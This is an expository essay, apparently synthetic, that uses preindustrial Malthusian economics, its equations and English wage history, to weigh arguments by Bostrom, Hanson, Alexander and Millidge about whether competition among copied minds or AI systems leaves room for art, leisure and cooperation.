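# Preindustrial Malthusian societies as evidence on whether competition leaves slack

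## The Malthusian model and what is meant by slack

For most of recorded history, the world's population grew very slowly and ordinary living standards hardly rose. In *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, the economic historian Brad DeLong puts world population at about 15 million in 3000 BC and 480 million in 1500, and guesses that a typical person lived on the equivalent of about $2.50 a day throughout. Economists usually explain this with a theory Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, published in 1798. When people have more than they need to replace themselves, population grows, and the extra people use up the gain. Economists call societies that work this way Malthusian.

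Those same societies put a great deal of labour into work that produced no food. *Church building and the economy during Europe's 'Age of the Cathedrals', 700-1500*, by Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues, compiles the construction histories of about 1,100 major churches in Western Europe. Prak (2008), in *Megastructures of the Middle Ages*, estimates that all building made up perhaps 5% of the medieval western economy, and describes a building boom from 1136, when work began on the new choir of Saint-Denis near Paris, to the mid-fourteenth century. Medieval Europeans also kept feast days and supported monks. If people used spare grain to raise more children, it is not obvious where the resources for these activities came from, or why the activities lasted.

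People who study AI are also interested in this history. AI systems that can copy themselves could multiply far faster than any human population, and many of them may one day compete for the same computers and energy. Farmers living near subsistence are the nearest large case available for examining whether such competition leaves room for anything else.

### Malthus's argument

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus argued that population grows geometrically if nothing stops it, doubling repeatedly, while farm output grows only arithmetically, by roughly equal additions. Something must therefore hold population down. Malthus distinguished preventive checks, which lower births (late marriage, celibacy), from positive checks, which raise deaths (disease, famine, war). In the first edition, he held that all of these checks were forms of "misery or vice".

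Later economists mostly dropped the contrast between geometric and arithmetic growth and kept a feedback loop, which needs only two claims. First, when land is fixed, more farmers means less output per farmer, because each has less land or worse land. Second, when people are better off, they marry earlier and more of their children survive, so population grows. CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, part of a free online textbook, gives a numerical example. Suppose 1,500 farmers each produce 500 kg of grain, which is just enough to keep their number steady. A better plough raises output to 600 kg each. Population then grows and plots shrink until there are 2,100 farmers, each producing 500 kg again.

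According to DeLong, families used extra food to raise more children, instead of eating better, because sons were a form of insurance. Between 3000 BC and 1500, the average woman had about 1.02 sons who lived to have children of their own, but by chance about one woman in three ended up with no surviving son. In a strongly patriarchal society, a widow without a son had nobody to speak for her or to secure her a share of anything. Families who could feed more children therefore had more, to improve the odds that a son would survive.

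In this theory, subsistence income is the income at which births equal deaths, so that population stays constant. It is not defined by calories. Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf (2010), in *The Determinants of Subsistence Income in a Malthusian World*, draw it as the point where two curves cross. Births rise with income, as the preventive check relaxes, and deaths fall with income, as the positive check relaxes. Anything that moves either curve changes subsistence income. If a new disease becomes established in a country, deaths exceed births at the old income, population shrinks and land per head rises, leaving a smaller population with a higher income per person. A custom of marrying later has the same effect by lowering births, and it causes less suffering.

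English wages show that subsistence income can be well above starvation level. Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*, points out that England's population was steady around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition income was at subsistence both times. Yet an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Two pounds a day, or 2,400 calories, would have kept the labourer himself alive and fit for work. Both wages left a margin above survival, though a thinner one than this comparison suggests, because he usually had a family to feed and housing to pay for.

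Malthus allowed for much of this. He wrote in the 1807 edition that want of food was the ultimate check on population, but "never the immediate check, except in cases of actual famine". *The Malthusian Trap*, a short introduction to the subject, notes that his second edition also let subsistence income differ between countries. DeLong's view is grimmer. He thinks the check on the typical family was overwhelmingly the positive one. His main evidence is that people in agrarian societies were perhaps four inches shorter than people now, which implies substantial malnutrition in childhood. The two views are compatible in principle, since a population can hold steady at many different incomes, depending on its diseases and marriage customs.

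### The model in symbols

A little algebra lets us ask how fast the loop works, which matters a great deal for what follows. The notation comes from the economist Lemin Wu's *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015), which has a model with two goods. The version below keeps only one.

Let A stand for productivity, L for land and H for population, and let everyone work. Total output is A·L^(1−γ)·H^γ. The exponent γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and describes how output responds to labour alone: with γ = 0.5, 1% more workers on the same land produce about 0.5% more. Dividing by H gives income per worker:

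y = A(L/H)^(1−γ)

Write ȳ for subsistence income. The yearly growth rate of population is then

n = δ ln(y/ȳ)

where δ (delta) is the strength of the demographic response. At y = ȳ the logarithm is zero and population stands still. With δ = 0.01 a year, a population that enjoys twice its subsistence income grows by about 0.7% a year.

To find the Malthusian equilibrium, the state in which population has grown until income is back at subsistence, set y equal to ȳ and solve for H:

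H = L(A/ȳ)^(1/(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling A eventually quadruples the population and leaves income per person unchanged. In the CORE textbook's example, the plough raises productivity by a fifth. The same rule would increase the number of farmers from 1,500 to 2,160, close to the textbook's 2,100. Wu applies the rule to the period from the first farmers to the Industrial Revolution, when world population rose about a thousandfold. A rise of only about thirtyfold in productivity in producing necessities would be enough to account for that growth.

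Now for the speed. Let g stand for ln(y/ȳ), the proportional gap between income and subsistence. Since land is fixed, the gap widens at the growth rate of productivity, gA, and narrows by (1−γ) times the growth rate of population:

dg/dt = gA − (1−γ)n = gA − (1−γ)δg

Consider first a windfall, a single improvement with no further progress after it, so that gA = 0. The gap then shrinks by a constant proportion each year, and half of it is gone after

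ln 2 / ((1−γ)δ)

years. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 that is 0.693/0.005, or about 139 years. The table follows a society in which productivity doubles overnight.

| Years after the doubling | Income relative to subsistence | Population growth per year | Population relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.69% | 1.0 |
| 139 | 1.41 | 0.35% | 2.0 |
| 277 | 1.19 | 0.17% | 2.8 |
| 416 | 1.09 | 0.09% | 3.4 |

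Population growth absorbs the windfall, but it takes four or five generations to absorb half of it. The value of δ is illustrative but reasonable. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates the half-life in England before the Industrial Revolution at 115 or 356 years, depending on whether the number of days worked is allowed to vary.

A fall in population can also produce a windfall. CORE Econ reports that England had just under five million people in 1280, when wages were 61% of their 1860 level. Plague then cut the population, which was still only 2.3 million in the 1490s, when wages were 96% of their 1860 level. By 1610 both had returned close to their 1280 levels. This is the textbook illustration of the Malthusian loop, though a slightly imperfect one, because plague kept returning and held population down for much of the period.

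If productivity keeps rising, population never quite catches up. The gap settles where the two forces balance, which means setting dg/dt to zero:

ln(y/ȳ) = gA / ((1−γ)δ)

Wu infers from the growth of world population that productivity rose by roughly 0.05% a year between the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. At that rate, income is 0.0005/0.005 = 0.1, or about 10%, above subsistence. It stays there without rising further for as long as the progress continues, while population grows by 0.1% a year.

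The 10% figure assumes slow progress. At 0.3% a year, six times as fast, the same formula gives an income about 80% above subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, and with their English estimates, productivity growth of 3% per decade doubles the long-run wage. So a fully Malthusian society can have an income well above the level at which its population would stay constant, as long as productivity keeps growing modestly and population responds slowly to income.

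### What slack means

Slack is the resources or time an agent can spend on ends that do not help it survive, grow or reproduce, without being displaced for doing so. The agent may be a person, a household, a monastery or a kingdom. The puzzle mainly concerns valued ends, which are things people want for their own sake, such as art, leisure, worship, friendship and play.

The term comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The blogger Scott Alexander uses it more broadly in *Studies On Slack* (2020) to mean the absence of competition. He imagines animals that can evolve an eye only in three steps, where each part requires 1% more food and none is useful until all three are in place. Under total competition, animals with only one part die out, but under looser competition their line may survive long enough to evolve the whole eye and then outcompete everything around it. This kind of slack eventually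 brings a competitive advantage, while the definition above also covers uses of resources that never do.

Its last clause, about not being displaced, is what separates slack from high income, and the model shows why. Suppose two kinds of household live side by side. One kind spends a share s of its income on things that do nothing for survival or children, the other spends nothing on them, and children take after their parents. The first kind has only (1−s)y to live and raise children on, so its numbers grow more slowly than its neighbours' by

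δ ln(1/(1−s))

a year. Income, y, has dropped out. Rich or poor, the spenders lose ground at the same rate. With s at 10% and δ at 0.01 the difference is about 0.1% a year, which halves the spenders' numbers relative to their neighbours' every 660 years or so.

On these assumptions, the English labourer of 1400, with his eighteen pounds of wheat, had a high income but, in the very long run, no slack. The assumptions are strong, since children do not copy their parents exactly and people pick up their neighbours' habits. But the example shows that we cannot settle the question by measuring wages alone.

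Slack can also exist without high income, and an agent can have it in one contest but not in another. In a poor village where the priest and the neighbours punish anyone who ploughs on a saint's day, no household can get ahead by working through the holiday. The holiday is therefore safe from competition within the village, however scarce grain is. It may still be threatened by competition from a neighbouring village where people work on saints' days, have more children and start to need more land.

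Whether we say an agent has slack also depends on how far ahead we look. An agent whose descendants will be displaced in six centuries is, for any purpose it could care about, free to act as it likes today.

### Four explanations

The art, leisure and religion of preindustrial societies could have come about in at least four ways, and a single cathedral might be an example of all of them.

Slack could take the form of a protected surplus. So far, workers in the model have kept everything they produce. Suppose instead that landlords own the land and compete for labour. They will pay each worker what one more worker adds to output, which is γy, or half of average output when γ = 0.5. Population now responds to the wage and stops growing when the wage falls to ȳ. With γ = 0.5, each worker then produces twice ȳ and the landlord keeps half. This half is rent, income from owning something scarce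 that nobody can readily increase. It is also surplus, the output left after the working population has received its subsistence income.

Population growth enlarges this surplus. If productivity doubles and population quadruples, wages end where they started and total rent quadruples. Clark makes the underlying point that David Ricardo's "iron law" was about wages, not income per person, which includes rent. Rent is exactly half of output only because of the model's exponent and its assumption of competitive wages; lords with serfs could take more, and tenants with firm customary rights kept more. Still, the result fits DeLong's remark that the elite of 1500 lived far more richly than the elite of 3000 BC while the typical person did not. The model does not explain what protects the surplus from competition among landlords. A lord who builds a chapel when his neighbour hires soldiers needs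 some reason, perhaps law, distance or a strong king, to expect that he will keep his land.

Another possibility is that cathedrals helped societies compete. Shared worship may have helped strangers trust each other, and a great monument may have discouraged attack. Alexander describes how a practice could help a group even when it puts each person who follows it at a disadvantage. Anyone who decides alone to compete less will be overtaken. But groups also compete with each other, and a group can bind its members to rules that limit competition among them when this makes the whole group stronger. His modern example is academic tenure, which frees researchers from yearly competition and may help a university produce better work. If this fully explains cathedrals, they were never slack in the strict sense, however sincerely people loved them, because competition would have supported them only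 as far as they strengthened the group.

Valued ends may also escape the loop because they do not feed population growth. The one-good model treats every gain in output as a gain in food. But if a mason learns to carve twice as many statues in a day, nobody has more children as a result, so population does not rise to absorb the improvement. Wu's full model rests on this difference between goods. DeLong (2022) adds one term to allow for it. If only a fraction 1/φ of production goes to necessities, equilibrium income is φ times as high as it would otherwise be, but fewer people are ever born. However, a household that goes without statues can raise another child, so this explanation also requires a reason why such households did not take over.

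The last possibility is a lag, in which competition was removing all these things but had not finished by 1800. This is more plausible than it sounds, because in the model a windfall has a half-life of 139 years and a habit that costs a tenth of income has one of 660. If there was a lag, practices that cost more than they return should shrink over the centuries unless people keep inventing new ones. A building boom from 1136 to the mid-1300s is too short to show whether competition was slowly reducing such spending or would have left it alone.

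## The view that competition at subsistence removes whatever does not pay

If cathedrals and feast days survived only because competition had not yet removed them, they would eventually have disappeared. The people who have argued hardest for this view of competition are mostly writers on the future: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander. They think the abundance of the last two centuries is unusual and life near subsistence is normal. They are mainly concerned with minds that run on computers, but the same mechanism makes a household with expensive habits lose ground to its thriftier neighbours, so preindustrial farmers are a fair test of it.

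### Why plenty might be temporary

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will continue to go well because it has gone well so far. He points out that people today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Hardly anyone donates to a sperm or egg bank at every opportunity, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Our ancestors' desires for sex and for looking after children once produced plenty of offspring, but with birth control they no longer do. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium.

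Bostrom (2009) thinks the present period of incomes above subsistence would end even if technology stood still. If present conditions froze, he writes, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated", because people who want large families or object to birth control leave more descendants, some of whom share those attitudes. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect in which the average woman had nine children.

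Slow human reproduction also keeps incomes high. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes a decade and a half to mature, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Bostrom then imagines uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would be an adult from the start, so the population might double in days. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Colonising space would not help for long, because exponential copying outruns any expansion limited by the speed of light. Unless something restricts copying, average income falls until nobody can afford to copy often, which is the Malthusian equilibrium again.

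In the Malthusian model, how fast a windfall disappears depends on δ, the strength of the demographic response, which was something like 0.01 a year for farmers. Suppose instead that copies double in number every week when their income is twice subsistence. Then δ is 1 per week, and half of a windfall is gone in about ten days instead of 139 years. Habits that use up income without helping survival or reproduction also disappear faster. The table shows how long a group that spends part of its income on such habits takes to halve in size relative to neighbours who spend nothing on them, assuming that children and copies always take after their parents.

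| Share of income spent | Farmers | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,400 years | 34 weeks |
| 5% | 1,350 years | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 660 years | 7 weeks |
| 30% | 190 years | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 100 years | 1 week |

Farmers could have kept up a modest luxury for most of recorded history, but among copies the same luxury would halve the relative numbers of those who kept it in well under a year.

### What selection might remove

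Competition could remove consciousness as well as leisure. In the scenario that Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", minds can be separated into modules, for arithmetic or language, say, and connected with modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, and may eventually hire an executive module to run its personal life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, as some people now grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and very capable economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom compares its parts to companies and states, which most of us value only for the sake of the people in them, but the parts of this economy would contain no people.

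This argument assumes that minds can be split into modules that are useful separately, and Bostrom admits that this may be wrong. An arithmetic module might have to fit its language module and its executive module so closely that a roughly human-sized bundle remains the best unit. He sees no strong reason to expect this, since the human design may be good only for something made of neurons.

His other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", needs fewer assumptions. The workers stay conscious, but constant, repetitive work earns the most. People enjoy jokes, games, dancing and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and nothing guarantees that they will go on helping. (Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as costly displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, and doubts it.)

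He says we have no strong reason to think either that such a future is the default or that it isn't.

### Dying out and dwindling

Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", and he distinguishes two senses in which others could outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth keeps falling. He thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, because their rivals would use up resources that could have supported many more worthwhile lives.

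If land and technology are fixed, one group can grow only at the expense of another, so a falling share means falling numbers. But in the Malthusian model the number of farmers was rising by about 0.1% a year. A minority that spent a tenth of its income on ends that did not help it reproduce would grow about 0.1% a year more slowly than everybody else. Its numbers would therefore barely change over a century, even as its share kept falling. A historian who found such a community equally large in 1000 and in 1500 could not conclude that competition had no effect on it.

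Bostrom considers how eudaemonic agents might protect themselves and finds most of the options weak. Property rights would help, but powerful rivals might steal, or lobby for laws that favour them. The agents' own values might drift over the generations. Many people might want such agents to exist in the far future, but one person's help makes almost no difference, so each has little reason to contribute. A country could tax the rivals and subsidise everyone else, but it would then grow more slowly than countries that did not, and selection would begin again among countries. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy early.

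Bostrom concludes that if the bad outcome is the default, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent it. He allows one exception, in which some eudaemonic agents happen to join the winning coalition in a war over resources. They would be safe afterwards if the coalition's members had been able to commit themselves permanently.

No single power ruled the world before 1800 (Bostrom calls such a power a "singleton"). So if Bostrom is right about competition between powers, every kingdom that taxed its peasants to build temples put itself at a disadvantage, unless the temples somehow repaid their cost.

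### What has held competition back

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander makes the argument more general. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Moloch stands for whatever it is that keeps a system going when everyone in it hates the result. His Malthusian example is an island of rats. The first to arrive have plenty of food and compose great works of art. Their descendants fill the island. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art at all. Any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct within a few generations. (By the table above, that is too fast for farmers, unless art takes up half their income or more.)

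Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest must copy them or be replaced. Once everyone has given it up, the advantage cancels out, but anyone who went back alone would fall behind. A factory owner in a highly competitive industry may want to pay higher wages and still be unable to. Similarly, he says, foraging may have been more enjoyable and healthier than farming, but farming peoples displaced foragers anyway, so each tribe had to take up farming or disappear.

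Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not eliminated art. One is that resources are sometimes so abundant that competition relaxes. He compares the present age to the period after a dead whale reaches the ocean floor, when the first animals to find it feast until the faster breeders catch up. Another is that bodies have limits, so a slave owner who does not let his slaves eat and sleep gets less work out of them. Alexander cites John Moes, a historian of slavery, who argued that ancient owners often paid their slaves and let them buy their freedom because skilled work is hard to supervise with a whip.

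Competition can also serve human values directly, as when firms compete for customers and workers, or politicians for votes. Alexander considers this fragile, since firms stop caring what workers want once they no longer need them. The reason he trusts most is coordination. Governments, guilds, religions and social disapproval can all punish people who try to get ahead by giving up a shared value. But these institutions also compete with each other, which limits how far they can protect anyone.

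He expects technology to weaken all four. Copying would use up the spare resources, for example, and machines do not need sleep. Farmers before 1800 had little to spare, except after a plague or a great improvement in farming. But unlike machines they needed rest, and they could coordinate because priests, lords and neighbours enforced rules such as the village ban on ploughing on saints' days.

Alexander also notices a problem with the idea that whoever breeds fastest wins. The Quiverfull movement consists of very religious Christians who have as many children as they can. According to its own articles, it could grow from 2% of the population to half within three generations if each family had eight children. But according to one of them, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at that rate, a couple with eight children would raise fewer than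 two who stayed, and the movement would shrink. A thrifty village could easily have lost its young people to more festive neighbours in the same way, so the farmers' column of the table is less reliable than it looks. Such losses may matter less for copied minds, which start out with exactly the values of the original, though Bostrom points out that the copies could still change as they learned.

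### Poor workers with human minds

Hanson (2016) accepts most of these premises but reaches a much more cheerful conclusion. *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulations, or ems. An em, which Bostrom calls an upload, is a software copy of a particular human brain that can work and be copied again. Employers can copy the best lawyer as easily as the worst janitor, so the wages of both fall towards the cost of the hardware they run on. According to a passage of the book reproduced on the economics website Econlib, this happens only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

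Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time a thousand people had been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds were available. Most ems would be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it.

Even so, these ems have friends, lovers and colleagues. Hanson thinks they would probably be more religious than people today and might sing in groups more. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, and they need not suffer hunger, illness or physical pain. Most can remember a long history of success and plenty of recent leisure, and Hanson concludes that to most of them "it seems good to be an em".

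Hanson assumes that nobody knows how to strip ems down to modules, so competition does not do this in his scenario. Brains are complex and poorly understood, so engineers can make small adjustments but cannot usefully reorganise them. He expects selection to weaken some inclinations, such as those towards art, sex and parenting, without removing any major human capacity. He and Bostrom therefore disagree more about whether the parts of a mind that earn money can be separated from the rest than about how strong competition is. Farmers were like ems in this respect, since a medieval landlord who wanted a ploughman had to take the whole person, including his need for company and his fear of hell.

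Hanson thinks this protection is temporary. He suggests that the em era might last only a year or two by the calendar, though its fast-running inhabitants would experience millennia, and that something stranger might follow. In the much longer run, he expects behaviour to become almost perfectly adapted to keeping itself going, unless a very strong government prevents it.

### How workers near subsistence could afford leisure

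Some of the ems' free time makes them more productive. In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows them more than six minutes of breaks per hour for this reason. These breaks are not slack, since an em who skipped them would earn less.

The rest comes from being the best in the world at a job. Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. A clan that does a job better than any other can charge extra, up to the difference between its productivity and the runner-up's, and still get the work. To estimate that difference, he treats ten billion people as random draws from a normal distribution of ability. On average, the best of them is 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and about 0.15 above the second best. Using the actual spread of wages, he calculates that the best worker is four to five times as productive as the median one but only a little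 over 3% more productive than the runner-up.

If productivity is highest at seventy hours a week, or ten hours a day, an advantage of that size allows about twenty minutes of extra leisure a day. Hanson thinks the real figure is higher, partly because real outliers are more extreme than a normal distribution predicts, and partly because the top clans might collude a little. Each of the five richest people in the world has recently been about 10% richer than the next, and a gap like that would allow an hour a day. Overall, he guesses two to six minutes of leisure per hour of work, on top of the productive breaks. Even this may be too low. If productivity peaks at seventy hours, working slightly less barely lowers output, so giving up 3% of output should free more than 3% of the working day.

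This extra income is a rent, like a landlord's, except that a talent, unlike a field, can be copied. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias objected that any copy of the best worker could offer to do the same job for one cent less. Many copies would do so rather than not run at all, the reader argued, until the wage fell to the cost of the hardware. Hanson replied that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing, and that its contracts can forbid them to work for less than will cover this. Clans without such contracts, he said, go bankrupt. The reader answered that contracts do not enforce themselves and that a single defector could ruin the arrangement. Hanson also granted that a clan might spend none of its surplus on leisure.

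So the ems' leisure depends on clans being able to discipline their own members, which is coordination in Alexander's sense. It also depends on how far wages are above subsistence. Bayesian Investor, in the review *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether the margin is 50% or 1%, and takes Hanson to be hinting at 50%. A margin of 1% would leave the ems almost nothing to spend on leisure.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2016, thinks Hanson's premises support different conclusions. Hanson predicts how ems would behave from how people behave, but he also says that most ems would be copies of a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why employers would not choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", in which case most of the book's social detail would be wrong. He also doubts that the ems' lives would be pleasant. Hanson argues that employers today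 hardly ever use pain to motivate skilled workers, so it probably does not work well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists.

Hanson agrees that ems would be workaholics. But he argues that productive people also tend to be happier, and to be married, religious and agreeable, so selecting for productivity would also select for much of a personal life. This may be true of the people around us, but it is less convincing when employers are picking one person in ten million, because traits that usually go together often don't at such extremes. Imagining how we would feel in an em's place doesn't teach us much either, as Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks that how people feel at work today is a slightly better guide.

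Caplan's objection is a serious problem for Hanson's ems, but it hardly applies to farmers, because nobody picked the best medieval ploughman and copied him a million times. Parents passed on their land and habits to whichever children survived, and survival depended in large part on chance.

### What this predicts about farmers

In *This is the Dream Time*, another post on his blog, Hanson says that our distant ancestors lived near subsistence and that their behaviour, despite their false beliefs, was mostly well adapted to their world. He considers our own period the strange one, because wealth protects us from the consequences of our mistakes. Nearly fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he largely stood by this view, though he regretted not having thought about how painful a return to stronger selection might be. In the opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, he writes that farmers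 had less leisure than foragers and spent less time on music and art. Religion and pressure to conform helped make them accept a way of life that could feel wrong to a forager. However, rich elites in the farming era often returned to forager-like habits in leisure, art, sex and fertility.

Together with the Malthusian model, these claims suggest several things that we can look for in the evidence:

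- Ordinary farmers should have had little time or income beyond what they needed to work and raise children, and less free time than foragers. The rest they did take should have helped them work.
- Spending on valued ends should follow windfalls. English labourers should have had more of it in 1400 than in 1650, when their wages bought half as much wheat.
- Most art and leisure should have belonged to people who lived on rents. Elites who spent freely and had few children should have lost their place to others.
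- If ordinary people kept up an expensive practice for many centuries, it should turn out either that the practice paid for itself or that somebody was enforcing it. When the enforcement stopped, the practice should have declined.
- Where two communities competed for the same land, the one that spent less on such things should have grown faster.

Almost any evidence could be made to fit this view. If a costly practice survived, a defender can say that it had a hidden benefit or that competition had not yet removed it. The second explanation becomes less plausible as the cost rises. A luxury that took 2% of income could easily have lasted until 1800 under steady pressure, so its survival is very weak evidence against the view. But if a people spent 30% of its income this way for a thousand years and got nothing back, its population should have shrunk to about a thirty-fifth of its original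 size relative to thriftier neighbours. Finding such a people that had not shrunk this much would be strong evidence against the view.

Medieval building is a difficult case. Prak's figure for building, 5% of the western economy, must include many houses and mills. Even if all of it had been pure luxury, a society that built this much would have taken about 1,350 years to halve in size relative to a rival for the same land that built nothing. The period of church building that Rijpma and colleagues cover, from 700 to 1500, is only 800 years.

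## The view that competition produces art, religion and cooperation

Slow competition is one explanation for how medieval Europeans kept building great churches for eight centuries. Another is that the churches were worth their cost. People who take this view agree that farmers lived under Malthusian competition, but doubt that it works against the things we value. They think competition gave humans their taste for friendship, play and worship, and that acting on that taste often helps people compete.

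### Values that evolved under scarcity

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a December 2025 talk in San Diego, the AI researcher Beren Millidge replies directly to Alexander's argument about Moloch. Humans, like every other species, evolved under severe Malthusian competition, yet they love their friends. Millidge argues that if such competition destroyed everything of value, creatures like us could not have evolved, so the theory must be wrong somewhere.

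Millidge argues that each of the basic human drives is useful in competition. People with friends have help when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity lead them to try things they would otherwise never learn. Anger makes them punish anyone who breaks an agreement, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to need agreements. Many other mammals have similar drives. Duty, justice and piety are more abstract, and he thinks societies developed them over generations by teaching the young whatever rules had helped people to cooperate.

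Competition need not make everyone alike, either. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they all live on sunlight in much the same water and compete intensely. Millidge's main explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. When one species does very well, others evolve to counter it, so its advantage shrinks and rarer species recover.

The same effect could have kept some variety among farmers. A village's only fiddler plays at every wedding and eats well. If a tenth of the households took up the fiddle, most of them would be short of work and would raise fewer children than the ploughmen. The number of fiddlers should therefore settle at the point where fiddling and ploughing support equally large families. A habit that reduces the number of children a household can raise by the same amount, however few people have it, would not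 be preserved in this way. The fiddler's trade also doesn't give him slack, because he would go hungry if he gave up weddings to play music that only he liked. Competition can also preserve variety that nobody wants, since thieves too do best when they are rare.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since he worries that our tastes will stop being useful. A reader who commented on *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* objected that evolution could have solved the same problems with different drives, as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. This objection is serious if the competitors are machines. Farmers, however, had inherited the same drives as the foragers before them, and the setting had changed. So we need to know which settings reward cooperation.

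### When cooperation pays

Millidge gives six conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, since they don't need to bargain with those they can overpower. They must have something to gain from each other, be able to communicate, and remember who has cheated them. Cheating must also be possible, because much of morality exists to prevent it. Finally, the agents must find it too hard to work out in each case whether cheating would benefit them. In Millidge's view, a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" roughly summarizes the fact that stealing usually ends badly for the thief, and anyone who could calculate the exceptions would have less use for the rule.

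A small example shows why memory and repeated dealings matter for cooperation. Suppose two farmers each gain three sacks of grain a year if they help each other at harvest. A farmer who accepts help and gives none gains five sacks that year, but his neighbour never helps him again, and each gains only one sack a year from then on. Let w be the chance that they will still be neighbours the next year. A farmer can expect 3/(1−w) sacks in total if he always helps and 5 + w/(1−w) if he cheats at once, so helping is better whenever w is above one half. The chance was well above that for villagers who farmed neighbouring strips for life, but well below it for a passing pedlar.

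A medieval village met most of Millidge's conditions, but peasants and their lord did not have equal power. Another reader of the talk pointed out that humans have been good to other humans of similar power and treated other animals very differently. If Millidge is right, we should expect a good deal of kindness among peasants and some among lords, but much less between peasants and lords.

Millidge doubts that AI systems would meet all the conditions. Some might become far more powerful than others, or pursue a single goal so narrowly that they had little to trade. They might read each other's thoughts, which would make cheating impossible, or merge instead of cooperating. They might also calculate when to cooperate and never need general rules. He thinks something like a civilisation could still result, and that AIs might even cooperate much better than people do, but that they would not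 have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

One of the readers thought this last problem arises well short of superintelligence. Ordinary people have thousands of habits that they drop as soon as the habits stop being useful. Someone who is kind only because kindness has benefited him so far will change when it stops benefiting him, whether he works this out each time or follows a habit. On this view, only a person who cares about a friend for the friend's own sake has a real friendship, and such caring is much more robust because it is innate. Farmers had plenty of it, but a landlord's generosity to his tenants could have had either motive, and records of what he gave them would look the same.

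### Paying to be believed

Friends are obviously useful, but it is harder to see what a household gains by burning its blankets or carving a roof beam. The usual explanation is costly signalling. People often need to know things about each other that they cannot see, such as who is strong or who has reliable allies. Because anyone can claim to be strong, the credible evidence is a display that only a strong person could manage.

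Suppose a strong chief harvests 100 sacks of grain a year and a weak one harvests 50. Their rivals cannot see into the granaries, but want to raid only weak chiefs, because strong ones would inflict heavy losses on them. A raid would take half of either chief's grain. The rivals leave alone any chief who holds a feast that uses up 30 sacks.

| | Harvest | Left with no feast, after a raid | Left after a feast, with no raid |
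|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chief | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Weak chief | 50 | 25 | 20 |

The strong chief does better by holding the feast, while the weak chief does better by skipping it and taking his chances, so rivals are right to conclude that a chief who holds one is strong. The feast shows this only if it uses up more than 25 sacks. If it used up only 20, the weak chief would hold one too, because he would have 30 sacks left instead of 25, and rivals could not tell from a feast which chief was strong.

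The strong chief still loses 30 sacks that he could have kept if his rivals had been able to look into his granary. Prospect's *Waste is good* describes the same problem in peacocks. The species would be better off if no male had to grow a large tail, but each male that grows a smaller one loses mates. Competition among individuals can therefore sustain a practice that leaves the group poorer. It had the opposite effect on Alexander's rats, who lost their art because it put each artist at a disadvantage.

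A feast feeds its guests, so much of the grain still supports somebody's children. Bostrom quotes a description of a more wasteful case, the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the north-west coast of America, in which chiefs competing for prestige publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. The description fits the theory, since only a rich chief can afford to destroy a great deal. But it does not show whether chiefs who destroyed more went on to gain allies or territory worth the loss, which is the evidence needed to test the theory.

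Art could work in the same way. A lord who keeps a poet, or pays masons to carve stone they could have left plain, shows that he has labour to spare. This would explain why patrons like their art to look expensive. It explains less well why people also sing at work and tell stories to their children, since doing so takes almost no labour and impresses nobody.

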